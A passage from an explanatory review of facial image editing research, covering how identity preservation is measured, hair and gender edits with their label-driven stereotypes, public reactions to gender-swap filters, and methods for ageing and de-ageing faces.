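| SDEdit | 0.65 | 0.85 | 95.7 | 70% |
| TF-ICON | 0.68 | 0.87 | 85.2 | 80% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 0.71 | 0.92 | 78.5 | 85% |
| UltraEdit | 0.74 | 0.89 | 65.3 | 88% |

Only three of the six methods present a choice between fitting the prompt and preserving identity. UltraEdit fits the prompt best, DragFlow preserves identity best, and InstructPix2Pix comes second on both. InstructPix2Pix beat the remaining three on both measures, including the mask-guided method, which Hu and colleagues describe as striking a favourable balance. The mask-guided method did have a better FID than InstructPix2Pix. SDEdit and TF-ICON are weaker at this task, so a poorer likeness doesn't always come with a better edit.

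DragFlow also illustrates a flaw in FID, which is that a method can score well by changing little. DragFlow is designed to move regions of a picture, not to change attributes. It has the lowest FID of the six because it leaves most of each photograph alone, so its results stay close to real photographs.

Varying the guidance scale of the mask-guided method gave a cleaner test. Raising it from 3 to 7.5 improved the fit to the prompt from 0.52 to 0.60 and lowered identity similarity only from 0.93 to 0.90. Raising it further to 12 improved the fit by just 0.03, while identity similarity fell by 0.07 and FID worsened from 70.4 to 82.1. The curve has the same shape as GANalyzer's.

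The prompt scores are about twice what this version of CLIP normally gives for a picture and a matching text, so their ranking is more trustworthy than their values. The paper also describes the increase in FID as a drop.

More recent editors follow instructions far better, but likeness hasn't necessarily improved as much. Ren and colleagues tested systems including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and ByteDance's Seedream 5 Pro on about 300 people, and concluded that good image quality and instruction following don't guarantee a good likeness. They work for Phota Labs, which sells an identity-preserving product that performed well in the test. *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026) reports "identity drift" in a commercial editor, which altered the structure of people's faces to suit the prompt. For instance, it made faces more symmetrical when asked for a professional look.

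In more favourable results from Nair and colleagues, most of the six editors tested, including Nano Banana and FLUX.1 Kontext, kept over 70% of the original similarity score across a sequence of four edits. Several did better with young faces than with old ones. The edits changed hair, accessories and head pose. The team left out changes to face shape because these affect identity, so the result is little evidence of how well editors preserve likeness when they change gender or ethnicity.

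### Can recognition systems still match the person?

A drop in similarity from 0.9 to 0.7 has no obvious practical meaning on its own. A recognition system uses a threshold to classify two pictures as showing the same person or different people. Its false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts, and its false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between pictures of the same person that it wrongly rejects. A stricter threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

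In 2024, Banerjee and colleagues measured how 26 kinds of edit affect these decisions. They used DreamBooth to fine-tune a text-to-image model on ten photographs of each person, then generated images of that person with each attribute. ArcFace and a newer network, AdaFace, compared the generated images with real photographs of the same people. The people came from CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), an older collection of internet photographs. The table gives false non-match rates at a threshold that allows one false match per 10,000 comparisons of different people.

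| Pictures | CelebA, ArcFace | CelebA, AdaFace | LFW, ArcFace | LFW, AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 33% | 8% | 10% | 5% |
| Generated, no attribute requested | 40% | 9% | 24% | 7% |
| Happy | 28% | 7% | 16% | 5% |
| Blond hair | 32% | 7% | 31% | 8% |
| Eyeglasses | 30% | 8% | 42% | 6% |
| Moustache | 32% | 6% | 71% | 11% |
| Young | 41% | 10% | 40% | 8% |
| Old | 48% | 21% | 43% | 17% |
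| Bald | 43% | 15% | 49% | 16% |
| Black hair | 51% | 13% | 87% | 16% |
| Male | 41% | 12% | 83% | 17% |
| Female | 55% | 17% | 59% | 25% |
| Anger | 62% | 21% | 60% | 18% |

Six attributes impaired matching with both networks on both datasets: black hair, baldness, male, female, old age and anger. Blond hair and a happy expression did little harm on CelebA, where their error rates were sometimes lower than those for real photographs.

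How much an edit appears to harm recognition depends largely on the photographs, the generation process, the match threshold and the recognition system. ArcFace failed to match a third of the unedited CelebA photographs, so editing explains only a small part of its 41% error rate there. On LFW, generating a person with no edit more than doubled ArcFace's errors. The 87% error rate for black hair falls to 6% at a looser threshold that allows one false match in 1,000, which suggests that most of those pictures had only narrowly failed. The rate for "female" is still 27% at that threshold, so that edit moved many faces much further from the originals. AdaFace made far fewer errors throughout.

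Banerjee and colleagues then fine-tuned DreamBooth differently, adding 30 example images for each attribute and a loss that compares the generated images with one another. On LFW, ArcFace's error rate for "male" fell from 83% to 10%, the same rate as for real photographs, and for "old" it fell from 43% to 13%. The paper states that the method reduced errors in all cases on CelebA, but its table shows some increases, such as from 30% to 50% for eyeglasses.

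The new method may also have preserved likeness partly by changing less. When the team used LLaVA to check its results on a third dataset, the model detected old age in only 25% of the relevant pictures and "male" in 35%. LLaVA is an unreliable judge, but such low figures suggest that many of the edits were weak or absent.

BLIP-Diffusion, another system in the study, failed in the opposite way. According to LLaVA, it added a hat every time it was asked, but ArcFace couldn't match 96% of the results to the person and AdaFace couldn't match 94%. The team's masked inpainting added a hat in 68% of cases and had an ArcFace error rate of 22%. InstantID added a hat in only 30% of cases and had a slightly higher error rate, 25%.

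### Training on the measure

Many editors learn from almost the same number that later measures their success. The expression editor in *PixelSmile* (2026), for example, has this identity loss:

L_ID = ½ Σ [1 − cos(Φ(G_i), Φ(P_i))]

Φ is ArcFace, G_i is a generated image and P_i is the image the editor should have produced. The sum covers two expressions of the same person. If the similarity is 0.8 for both, the loss is 0.2.

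Training lowers this loss by raising ArcFace similarity, so a high ArcFace score afterwards shows that the training worked but is weak evidence that people would see a better likeness. The editor may have learned to adjust details that affect the ArcFace score but not the likeness a viewer sees, as AttDiff-GAN seems to have done with its classifier when trained without its reconstruction loss. Identity adapters such as InstantID raise a similar concern, because they take their description of the face from one recognition network and then score well on another.

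*LAFR* (2025), which restores damaged photographs of faces, uses the term "metric leakage" for training a system with the same face-recognition network that later scores it. Adding an ArcFace loss in training improved the ArcFace-based test score, so *LAFR* uses ArcFace only for the test. *MYSTIQUE* includes AdaFace in its identity loss, so testing that system with AdaFace would have the same weakness.

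Results from video suggest that the gains can be real. In *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025), training with an ArcFace reward raised ArcFace similarity from 0.578 to 0.694. Similarity also rose from 0.581 to 0.699 under a second recognition network not used in the reward, so the improvement was not specific to ArcFace. Because both networks were trained for the same task, the improvement could still reflect something that recognition networks have in common and people don't, which only human judges can rule out.

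### What "the same person" means

Even an independent network's similarity score doesn't show how similar an edited face should be to the original. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025) found in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* that traits such as hair colour, and even image contrast, affect a face's position in the embedding space, although the networks are trained only on people's identities. The effect varied by attribute and network. When an edit changes someone's apparent gender or ethnicity, some of the lost similarity therefore comes from the requested change itself.

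Researchers could find out how much a perfect hair-colour edit should lower the similarity between the original and edited faces by photographing people before and after they dye their hair. For age, they can compare photographs taken decades apart. No such pairs exist for a change of ethnicity, so nobody knows whether the right similarity is 0.8 or 0.4. After GANalyzer's strongest change from White to Black, the recognition system still matched only 29% of the faces to their originals. It is unclear from this figure whether the edit destroyed features it should have kept or the recognition system relies on features the edit had to change.

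Ren and colleagues argue that strangers judging an output can compare it with a reference photograph but may miss the subtle features by which friends recognise someone. In part of their study, the only judges were the ten people depicted and others who knew them personally, and they did not know which system had made each picture. A friend could say whether the woman in the studio portrait still looks like herself as a blonde, but could judge a male version of her only for resemblance, as with a brother.

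The request may also leave unclear which features to preserve. One user who asks for a male version of a woman's face may want short hair and a beard but the same jaw and brow, while another may expect a heavier jaw and brow as well. The first edit would score higher on identity and the second probably higher on attribute accuracy, but each would be right for the user who wanted it.

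## What does it take to change hair or gender?

Changing hair colour should affect only one region of the picture, so there is little doubt about what should stay the same. In *A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks*, Nickabadi, Saeedi Fard and colleagues (2022) class hair colour as a local attribute, meaning that a viewer can judge it from one part of the face, and gender as a global one, because it depends on features all over the face. Hair is still harder to edit than most local attributes because its outline and texture vary much more than those of a nose or a mouth.

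### Colour, structure and shape

*Barbershop* (Zhu, Abdal and colleagues, 2021) follows earlier work on hair editing in dividing a hairstyle into three components. Shape is the region of the picture that the hair covers, structure is the coarse pattern of curls and locks inside that region, and appearance is the fine detail, including colour. These terms have no precise definition, and what other researchers call texture overlaps with both structure and appearance.

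A model can turn the black hair in the studio portrait blond without moving a strand. But cutting the same hair to a short bob uncovers the woman's neck, perhaps an ear, and some of the background. The photograph doesn't show what was behind the hair, so the model has to invent it. If the new cut has no bangs, the model may have to invent a forehead as well. The new hair also has to match the lighting in the portrait, because hair picks up reflected light and colour from the face, clothes and background, and the head and shoulders affect the shadows. Hair copied from another photograph can therefore look pasted on even if every strand is sharp.

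*HairCLIP* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) controls hair colour and cut through different layers of StyleGAN. Like StyleCLIP, it uses a mapper to change the portrait's latent code, which it splits into coarse, medium and fine parts. The requested hairstyle guides changes to the coarse and medium parts, while the requested colour guides changes only to the fine part.

The requested hairstyle and colour are both CLIP codes, which can come from text or a reference photograph. To train the system to copy a colour, Wei and colleagues compared only the average colour of the hair in the reference and edited images, which is three numbers. For the hairstyle, they had to compare CLIP codes of the hair regions, which have 512 numbers each.

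The table groups their results for ten text descriptions. PSNR covers only the pixels outside the hair both before and after the edit.

| Edit | Descriptions | Identity similarity | PSNR outside the hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | Purple, green, blond | 0.87–0.90 | 30.0–30.8 |
| Cut only | Afro, bob, bowl cut, mohawk | 0.78–0.85 | 26.4–28.1 |
| Both | Brown braid, yellow crew cut, grey perm | 0.76–0.82 | 25.8–26.3 |

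Changing the cut reduced the person's likeness more than changing the colour did, and it also altered parts of the picture outside both the old and new hair. The model needed a loss term to keep the colour when the cut changed, but not to keep the cut when the colour changed. It also needed one to preserve the person's identity. When Wei and colleagues removed this identity loss and changed only the hairstyle, similarity fell from 0.85 to 0.25.

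### Barbershop: copying a hairstyle from a photograph

Many cuts are hard to describe in words, so a user may prefer to supply a picture of the hair they want. Suppose the woman in the studio portrait wants the curly bob in a reference photograph of someone else. Barbershop first segments both photographs, labelling every pixel as hair, skin, background or another category. It then combines the labels into a target mask M, which has hair wherever the reference photograph has hair and the portrait's categories elsewhere. A simple rule fills the gaps left by her long hair.

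Next, the software aligns both pictures with the mask. It inverts each one into StyleGAN and searches for a nearby code w that minimises

L_align = XEnt(M, Segment(G(w))) + λ L_s

The first term penalises generated pixels that fall into the wrong category, and L_s penalises changes in the style of the original region. For the portrait, the result shows a similar woman whose hair has the outline of the bob. The generator has already synthesised her neck and the background behind it.

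Alignment loses details such as moles and individual locks. Barbershop recovers many of them from a structure tensor F, a grid of 32 by 32 positions with 512 numbers at each, which it calculated when it inverted the original photographs:

F_align = m · F_original + (1 − m) · F_w

Here m is 1 where the original picture and the target mask have the same category, and 0 where they differ. F_w is the grid produced by the aligned code. The software can therefore copy her mouth and chin from the original but must use the aligned version for the newly exposed neck.

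Finally, it blends the two pictures by taking the grid's hair positions from the reference and the rest from the portrait. It also takes a weighted average of the two appearance codes, which control fine detail and colour. StyleGAN then draws the whole picture from the combined code, which makes the edges and lighting more consistent than pasting would.

Inversion took about three minutes per photograph, and each combination took another two. Zhu and colleagues ran two comparisons with 396 participants each: 95% preferred Barbershop's results to those of LOHO, an earlier method, and 96% preferred them to MichiGAN's. Barbershop sometimes removed jewellery, and it handled thin wisps of hair that partly reveal the skin poorly. Combining photographs taken from different angles could produce an anatomically unlikely head, because the target mask copies the hair's outline from the reference. HairCLIP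 handles such differences better because it compares CLIP codes instead of positions, but it loses some of the hair's fine structure.

### H-Adapter: drafting the hair first

Jeong, Cho and Park (2026), in *H-Adapter*, reverse Barbershop's order. Their diffusion system drafts the new hair on the portrait and then takes the outline from the draft. For the curly bob, it works as follows:

1. FLUX.2, a general image editor, removes the woman's hair to produce a bald portrait.
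2. The diffusion model runs one denoising step on the whole picture, guided by the reference photograph. The attention weights indicate where the hair should go on her head, and the software turns them into a rough mask.
3. The model inpaints hair inside this mask in about 20 steps.
4. A segmentation network finds the exact hair region in the draft.
5. The model starts again from the original noise and inpaints only that region.

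The second step relies on an image adapter that Jeong and colleagues trained with the loss

L = E[‖(ε − ε_H) · M‖²] + 0.1 E[‖(ε_H − ε₀) · (1 − M)‖²]

M is 1 in the hair and 0 elsewhere, ε is the noise actually added, and ε_H and ε₀ are the predictions with and without the adapter. The loss trains the adapter to use the reference inside the hair and penalises any effect the adapter has elsewhere. The team had no photographs of people before and after a haircut, so they used each of 68,058 single photographs as its own reference, and added 9,188 pairs of video frames showing the same person with the head at different angles.

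The table gives the results for about 2,900 pairs of CelebA-HQ portraits in which the two heads were turned more than 15 degrees apart. The last column comes from a separate study in which 53 people cast 3,193 votes.

| System | FID | CLIP similarity to the reference | PSNR outside the hair | Votes preferring H-Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-Adapter | 12.47 | 0.659 | 23.06 | – |
| FLUX.2 alone | 12.66 | 0.643 | 25.35 | – |
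| HairFastGAN | 12.78 | 0.649 | 24.40 | 55.3% |
| HairCLIPv2 | 13.44 | 0.623 | 23.63 | 81.1% |
| Style-Your-Hair | 15.95 | 0.649 | 22.80 | 72.3% |
| Stable-Hair | 25.79 | 0.640 | 22.39 | 72.9% |
| HairFusion | 28.03 | 0.626 | 17.26 | 80.4% |

Overall, H-Adapter won 72.7% of the votes, but its lead over HairFastGAN, a GAN from 2024, is small. The significance test for that lead (p = 0.011) treats all votes as independent, although each participant could cast many. HairFastGAN is also faster, taking 0.78 seconds per picture compared with 3.05 for H-Adapter. FLUX.2 without hair-specific training came close to H-Adapter on realism and preserved the rest of the picture better, but its hair was less similar to the reference.

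Hair-editing methods are still weakest at copying the hairstyle accurately. The language model GPT-4o gave H-Adapter 4.23 out of 5 for preserving everything except the hair but only 3.11 for reproducing the hairstyle, and no other specialised method in that test reached 3 for the hairstyle. H-Adapter generally put the hair in a plausible place, but sometimes the bangs didn't cover the forehead and eyebrows as they did in the reference image.

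Removing the old hair first can also cause errors. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Leakage*, point out that a bald portrait often keeps a faint shadow of the original hair, which a diffusion model can learn to use to redraw it. In their basic system, the new hair region overlapped the old one by more than 85% in 37.86% of cases. They reduced this to 3.17%, mainly by training the network to produce different features when they paired the same bald portrait with different hairstyles. Some overlap may be legitimate, since two people can have similar haircuts, but that can't explain such a large drop.

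The reference person's face can leak into the result as well. To prevent this, Li and colleagues trained a discriminator D to judge whether a set of hair features z and a bald portrait came from the same person, and trained the hair encoder to minimise

L_adv = E[(D(z) − 0.5)²]

At 0.5, the discriminator does no better than chance, which suggests that the hair features carry little information about identity. This raised identity similarity from 0.76 to 0.80. On CelebA-HQ, the complete system preserved identity better than the older Barbershop (0.80 against 0.73) and produced more realistic images (FID of 16.53 against 26.69), but it copied the reference hair less exactly (LPIPS difference of 0.356 against 0.306). In a blind study, 22 participants rated the system above HairFusion and Stable-Hair for hairstyle, identity and realism.

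Li and colleagues used two image encoders for hair because they found that CLIP's codes reflected texture better and DINOv2's reflected shape better. *Stable-Hair v2* (2025) addresses how to keep a transferred hairstyle consistent across several views of the same head.

### What a model changes under the label "Male"

A gender edit alters the face and often the haircut too, with all the difficulties described above. In CelebA, "Male" is one of 40 yes-or-no labels, and many of the others record traits that differ between its photographs of men and women. The table uses the list of labels in the survey by Liu and colleagues.

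| Trait | Related CelebA labels | Likely change towards "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Facial hair | 5_o_Clock_Shadow, Goatee, Mustache, No_Beard, Sideburns | Stubble or a beard |
| Make-up and skin | Heavy_Makeup, Wearing_Lipstick, Rosy_Cheeks | Less make-up, rougher skin |
| Eyebrows | Arched_Eyebrows, Bushy_Eyebrows | Thicker and flatter |
| Hairline | Receding_Hairline, Bald | Higher |
| Accessories | Wearing_Earrings, Wearing_Necklace, Wearing_Necktie | Less jewellery |
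| Hair length | None | Shorter |
| Width of the jaw | None | Broader |

Some of these differences are anatomical. *Facial Feminization Surgery*, a medical review, describes operations that lower the hairline, reshape the brow and reduce the jaw and chin. Others, such as lipstick, earrings and long hair, are conventions that vary with culture and period. The label "Male" doesn't separate anatomy from convention. A model trained on it learns whatever distinguishes the two groups of photographs, including how celebrities dress for the camera.

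A made-up example shows how strong such a cue can be. Suppose that 50% of the photographs labelled female show lipstick, compared with 1% of those labelled male. In a collection with equal numbers of both, the share of lipstick wearers labelled female is

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.01) ≈ 98%

A classifier trained on this collection would treat lipstick as strong evidence that a face is a woman's. An editing model trained to raise that classifier's "female" score could achieve much of the increase by adding lipstick, whatever the rest of the face looked like.

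The classification loss also rewards typical faces more than unusual ones. StarGAN's penalty, −log p, is 0.36 when the classifier gives the requested gender a probability of 0.7, but only 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. A woman with short hair and no make-up may be an accurate result for the request "female", but if the classifier is less certain about her, training pushes the editor towards longer hair and more make-up. The adversarial loss rewards resemblance to real photographs, which should limit caricature. But it doesn't require each edited face to be unusual as many real faces are, and a conventional face is usually the safest output.

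The same bias affects the scores. If the test classifier was trained on the same labels, it will count a face with all the usual cues as a success and may fail an edit that reshapes only the brow and jaw. AttDiff-GAN's 100% accuracy at changing women into men therefore shows that its results had features the classifier associates with men, but those features could be stereotypes. Checking the other labels for unwanted changes doesn't solve the problem. CelebA has no label for hair length, so an editor could lengthen every woman's hair without affecting the score for non-target attributes. Losing a moustache would count as an unwanted change, although most users asking for a female version would expect it.

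Reference photographs and written instructions give users more choice. StarGAN v2 still divides faces into male and female, but a user can pick a reference with short hair or no make-up. With text, a user can ask for a wider jaw without mentioning gender. Prompts that do name a gender can still produce stereotyped images. *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023) examined how three text-to-image systems misrepresented non-cisgender people, whose gender differs from the one assigned to them at birth. The researchers compared photorealism, nudity, and the use of symbols and flags in images of different identities, and surveyed non-cisgender people about possible harms and remedies.

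### Two views of gender filters

These edits reached a mass audience in May 2019, when the messaging app Snapchat released two gender filters. A writer for Refinery29 (2019) reported that the female filter gave her smooth skin, long hair and large eyes, while the male filter gave her a strong jaw and stubble. She concluded that the filters reinforced traditional gender norms.

Some transgender people welcomed gender-swap filters. Axios' *Snapchat’s new gender-changing filter provokes strong reactions* (2019) reported that the filters gave some LGBTQ users a safe, digital way to explore how they might look. WHYY's *In gender-swap photo filters, some trans people see therapy* described a similar hope that such tools could help people struggling with their gender identity. Who What Wear later interviewed Asher Wang, then 24, for *FaceApp Isn't Just for Fun Filters*. During a bout of gender dysphoria,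 the distress of a mismatch between body and gender identity, he looked for a gender-swap app, ran his photograph through FaceApp and immediately felt better. Wang credits the images with making him realise that he was transgender, and many commenters on his TikTok video described the same experience.

Others objected that the filters turned a serious matter into a joke. VICE's *Snapchat’s Gender-Swapping Photo Filters Can Result in Real Transphobia* gives the example of a man who used his "female" picture to get matches on the dating app Tinder. Refinery29 quoted a Twitter user who asked people enjoying the filters to bring the same attitude to meeting transgender and non-binary people. *Facing Identity* (2024) adds that gender-swap filters reinforced the idea of two genders and caused some trans users dysphoria. Such pictures can therefore relieve dysphoria in some people and cause it in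 others, but these press interviews and personal accounts don't show how common either reaction is.

Some critics object that the filters offer only two fixed results. *Facing Identity* describes workshops in which Kat Brewster and trans participants designed an alternative. Their filter would let people play with aspects of their face without reference to gender categories, and control who could see the pictures and how the company used their data.

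Surgeons have encountered the same limitation. *Assessing Preferences of Facial Appearance in Transgender and Gender Nonbinary Patients* notes that non-binary patients may not want a uniformly masculine or feminine face. The researchers therefore showed transgender and non-binary patients a range of images from "masculine" to "feminine" for each of several facial regions. A photo editor could offer the same choice with separate sliders for the jaw, brow and hairline. Garibi and colleagues' identity tuning method can adjust one part of a face at a time, which suggests that this is technically feasible.

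## How is a face made older or younger?

Most editing systems treat hair colour and gender presentation as categories, but age is a number, and CelebA records it only as a yes-or-no label, "Young". How a face ages also depends on the stage of life. Bone growth reshapes a child's skull and can widen a narrow face, whereas an adult's face changes mainly in its skin, hair and fat. An editor that only adds or removes wrinkles might make a woman of thirty look fifty, but it can't make her look convincingly like a girl of six.

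Making a woman's face younger has one correct result, the face she once had, but she could age in many different ways. *DiverAge* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this variety to genes, environment and lifestyle. For example, she could reach seventy with quite different skin depending on how much she smoked or sat in the sun.

### From age groups to a single number

Early GANs for ageing sorted faces into age groups and used each group as a label, much as StarGAN uses hair colours. Some trained separate generators for different age gaps. Others, such as PFA-GAN, chained several networks that each covered a narrow span of years. *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space* (Luevano, Korshunov and Marcel, 2025) points out that errors accumulate along such a chain, and that it can't handle age gaps not used in training. Lifespan Age Transformation (2020)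 used a continuous age axis instead, with six trained age groups as fixed points.

SAM (2021) accepts the target age itself. Its encoder takes a photograph x and an age a and outputs a code in StyleGAN's W+ space, from which the unchanged generator draws the new face y. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *MyTimeMachine*, give its loss as

L = λ₁ L₂(y, x) + λ₂ LPIPS(y, x) + λ₃ L_ID(y, x) + λ₄ |a − DEX(y)|

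The first three terms of the loss reward similarity to the portrait in pixels, visual features and face embedding. The last rewards closeness to the target age, as estimated by DEX, a network that estimates age from a picture. SAM then returns y to the original age and applies the same loss again. Almost everything SAM learns about ageing comes from DEX, so it learns how faces age on average.

FADING (2023) brought diffusion models to face aging. It inverts the photograph, then changes the age in the text description. It controls the model's attention to limit the edit to age-related pixels, so it alters texture more than the shape of the face.

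### TimeMachine: separate codes for age and identity

A network's description of someone's age usually contains traces of who that person is. Mi, Yan and colleagues (2025) remove most of these traces in *TimeMachine* by averaging. They collected about a million face images, 96% of them from the web collection LAION-Face, and ran each through MiVOLO, an age estimator that also outputs a list of 384 numbers describing apparent age. For each age from 1 to 85, they averaged the lists of all the faces estimated to be that age. This gave them one code per year of age, which should represent what faces of that age have in common.

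The image generator is Stable Diffusion, with its original weights unchanged. It receives four inputs: the age code, a phrase such as "25 years old", the person's face embedding and a caption. Each input passes through its own attention branch, and the model adds the weighted results. Removing the two age inputs raised the average age error from 3.2 to 20.6 years, while identity similarity stayed at 0.68. Removing the face embedding instead raised the age error only to 4.3 years, but similarity fell to 0.09.

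The first of these results also suggests that ageing itself reduced TimeMachine's similarity scores very little. Faces that had barely aged scored no higher than those that had aged more, so most of the loss probably came simply from redrawing the face.

In the main test, the team changed 500 CelebA-HQ portraits to seven ages from 10 to 70. TimeMachine missed the target age by 3.1 years on average, with an AdaFace similarity to the input of 0.682. FADING came second on both measures, at 4.7 years and 0.668, and SAM reached 5.1 years and 0.413. The other baselines were Lifespan, CUSP, IP-Adapter and PhotoMaker. The team measured the age errors with MiVOLO, which had also labelled the training data. With four other age estimators, TimeMachine's error ranged from 4.1 to 8.8 years but was still the lowest each time. In a blind study with 49 participants, 70% to 75% of judgments favoured TimeMachine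 over SAM or FADING on age, identity and quality. It struggled with objects in front of the face and with making people look much younger.

### AgeBooth: blending young and old

Identity adapters often preserve a person's age along with the likeness. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AgeBooth*, address this with very little data. They fine-tune a text-to-image model on about ten photographs of people aged 10 to 20, and separately on about ten of people aged 70 to 80. Each run produces a small set of weight changes, Δθ. The simplest way to get the ages in between is to mix them:

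Δθ = α Δθ_young + (1 − α) Δθ_old

Mixing the weight matrices directly often blurred the background and added stray wrinkles, so AgeBooth splits each matrix into its singular vectors and singular values, mixes those, and multiplies them back together. It mixes the text prompts in the same proportion, and an existing adapter supplies the person's identity.

On CelebA-HQ faces, AgeBooth with the PuLID adapter missed target ages of 15, 45 and 75 by 2.8, 4.3 and 4.0 years. At 75, PuLID alone missed by 24.7 years, FADING by 12.6 and SAM by 6.4. AgeBooth's accuracy depends heavily on the adapter. With InstantID or InfiniteYou, its error at 75 stayed above 23 years. Zhu and colleagues describe an identity test on real photographs of the same people at different ages but report no scores from it. AgeBooth draws a new portrait, with new clothes and background, instead of editing the original photograph.

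### Face Time Traveller: fuller prompts and a corrected inversion

A prompt such as "a woman aged 70" leaves out much of what affects how a face ages. *Face Time Traveller* (Kar, Ghadiya and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to describe the person's skin tone and texture and a likely external cause of aging, such as a habit or the surroundings, then adds the description to the prompt. Its system, FaceTT, is a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on FFHQ-Aging, a dataset that sorts the FFHQ portraits into ten age groups.

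FaceTT also changes the inversion. It stores the intermediate pictures on the way from photograph to noise, then compares each new picture with the stored one on the way back and corrects the difference. When it rebuilds the original, it applies the full correction. For the aged version, it multiplies the correction by

exp(−1.2 θ)

where θ is the angle between the stored and the new picture as seen from the starting noise. The factor is 1 when the two agree and 0.55 at half a radian, about 29 degrees. The correction therefore weakens as the edit moves the face away from the original. This takes 5 seconds per image, compared with about 130 for FADING, which optimises its inversion for every photograph.

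The average age error on FFHQ-Aging was 11.4 years for FaceTT, 13.5 for FADING, 16.4 for CUSP and 21.8 for HRFAE, an older GAN method. When young CelebA-HQ faces were edited to look 60, the age estimator Face++ estimated an average age of 62 for FaceTT's results and 70 for FADING's. But Face++ also estimated an age of 65 for real photographs labelled 60, because the labels came from a different estimator, DEX.

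### DiverAge: several futures for one person

DiverAge builds on Diffusion Autoencoders and generates different candidate faces by varying the random noise. If it drew each age independently, a woman's face at fifty and at sixty might look like two different women. Zou and colleagues therefore measured how similar real people's faces remain as they age. They sorted pairs of photographs of the same person into eight age groups and averaged the embedding similarity for each pair of groups. Similarity fell as the age gap grew, most sharply in childhood, and the pattern was the same with three recognition systems.

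DiverAge generates all eight ages together and uses this pattern to guide the last denoising steps. The guidance reduces

L = (1/56) Σ max(0, Z_ij − S_ij)

where Z_ij is the expected similarity between age groups i and j, rescaled so that it equals 1 within a group, S_ij is the similarity in the generated sequence, and the sum covers all 56 ordered pairs of different groups. If the expected value is 0.9 and the generated faces reach 0.7, the pair adds 0.2 to the sum. At 0.95 it adds nothing. The guidance can thus stop a face from drifting into someone else's, but it can't correct a face that changes too little.

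The team trained on 66,928 FFHQ images and tested on 3,072. With one result per face, DiverAge had an age error of 3.1 years and an identity similarity of 0.54. CUSP had a slightly lower age error, 2.9 years, but its similarity was only 0.34. AgeTransGAN had the best similarity, 0.58, but an error of 6.7 years. The guided sequences deviated from the real pattern by 0.056 on average, compared with 0.086 for PADA, the team's earlier system.

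To test variety, DiverAge made ten candidates for each of 500 faces. Their average LPIPS difference was 0.109, compared with 0.030 for PADA, at about the same age error. The candidates still cover a narrow range of the ways a person might age, since they differ mainly in wrinkles, skin texture and pigmentation. Features such as hairstyle may not change consistently with age.

### Why the age errors can't be compared

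The table puts the four sets of results together. The AgeBooth figures are averages over its three target ages, with PuLID as the adapter.

| System tested | Test faces | Its age error | SAM | FADING | CUSP | Its identity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeMachine | CelebA-HQ, seven ages | 3.1 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 12.2 | 0.68, against the input |
| AgeBooth | CelebA-HQ, three ages | 3.7 | 5.2 | 8.2 | – | – |
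| FaceTT | FFHQ-Aging, ten age groups | 11.4 | – | 13.5 | 16.4 | 0.69, after a round trip |
| DiverAge | FFHQ, eight age groups | 3.1 | 4.8 | – | 2.9 | 0.54, against the input |

CUSP's error is 2.9 years in one study and 16.4 in another. The studies use different estimators, faces and target ages, so FaceTT's error of 11.4 years doesn't show that it is worse than DiverAge. Qi and colleagues point out an additional problem with the identity scores. Face embeddings depend on age, so comparing an aged face with the input photograph favours systems that change the face little.

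### The round trip from 40 to 60 and back

Kar and colleagues propose a test that needs no photograph of the person at the target age. The software ages a face from 40 to 60, takes the result back to 40, and compares the embedding of this final picture with that of the original. A low score shows that the editor lost part of the person's identity along the way. A high score is much weaker evidence that the editor works, because the test doesn't check the face at 60. An editor that returned every photograph unchanged would score a perfect 1, as would one that aged everybody wrongly but reversibly. For example, if a man went bald at fifty but the editor gives him a full head of grey hair, the mistake doesn't affect the score as long as the return trip turns the hair brown again. StarGAN's reconstruction loss doesn't penalise such mistakes either. SAM is trained on such round trips, so the test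 measures something close to what SAM was trained to do.

Kar and colleagues ran both this test and a comparison with real photographs on five celebrities, with one picture each from three age ranges.

| System | Round trip | Against a real photograph at the target age |
|---|---|---|
| CUSP | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| HRFAE | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| FADING | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| FaceTT | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Every score fell in the second test. Part of the drop is unrelated to ageing, because two real photographs differ in pose and lighting, while a round trip usually restores both. The four systems ranked in the same order in both tests, so the round trip did provide some information about them. HRFAE came second to last, and it got its score by often producing results nearly identical to the input. This also earned it the highest rating for preserving identity in a user study with 35 participants.

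### How far can age move before recognition fails?

Luevano and colleagues tested how many years an editor can add to or remove from a face before a recognition system no longer matches it to the original person. Like InterFaceGAN, their method moves every face along a single age direction, in StyleGAN2's W space. They found the direction by regression on the ages of 1,336 faces instead of by separating young faces from old ones. A step of a given size doesn't add the same number of years to every face, so they fitted a separate curve for each of nine age groups to convert step size into years. They then edited 3,494 other faces and looked for the range of ages within which the system still matched 75% of the results to the original person.

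With the recognition network IResNet50, children could be made many years older and elderly people many years younger, but the reverse edits soon reached their limits. This is partly unavoidable, since a seven-year-old can only be made a few years younger. Middle-aged faces could be changed by many years in both directions. A second network, EdgeFace, tolerated larger changes in every group and still matched children at apparent ages from 2 to 30. The limit therefore depends on the recognition system as much as on the editor. Changing only certain numbers in the code, chosen by statistical analysis of which ones carry identity and age, allowed somewhat larger edits.

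An aged face can match the original and still be wrong. Zou and colleagues found that real people's likeness to their younger selves falls most sharply in childhood, so a child who still matches after ageing to 30 may have kept too much of a child's face. The Idiap team avoided the question of accuracy in its public dataset by using 20,000 invented people, each shown at ten ages. Researchers can use the dataset to test cross-age recognition and online age checks.

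### Photographs taken decades apart

The only direct test of an age edit is to compare the result with real photographs of the same person at the target age. Few photograph collections make this possible. *MeInTime* (2026), which restores damaged photographs using pictures of the same person at another age, notes the lack of a benchmark of everyday photographs with known identities and reliable ages. Its own set covers 20 public figures, with photographs taken at least 20 years apart.

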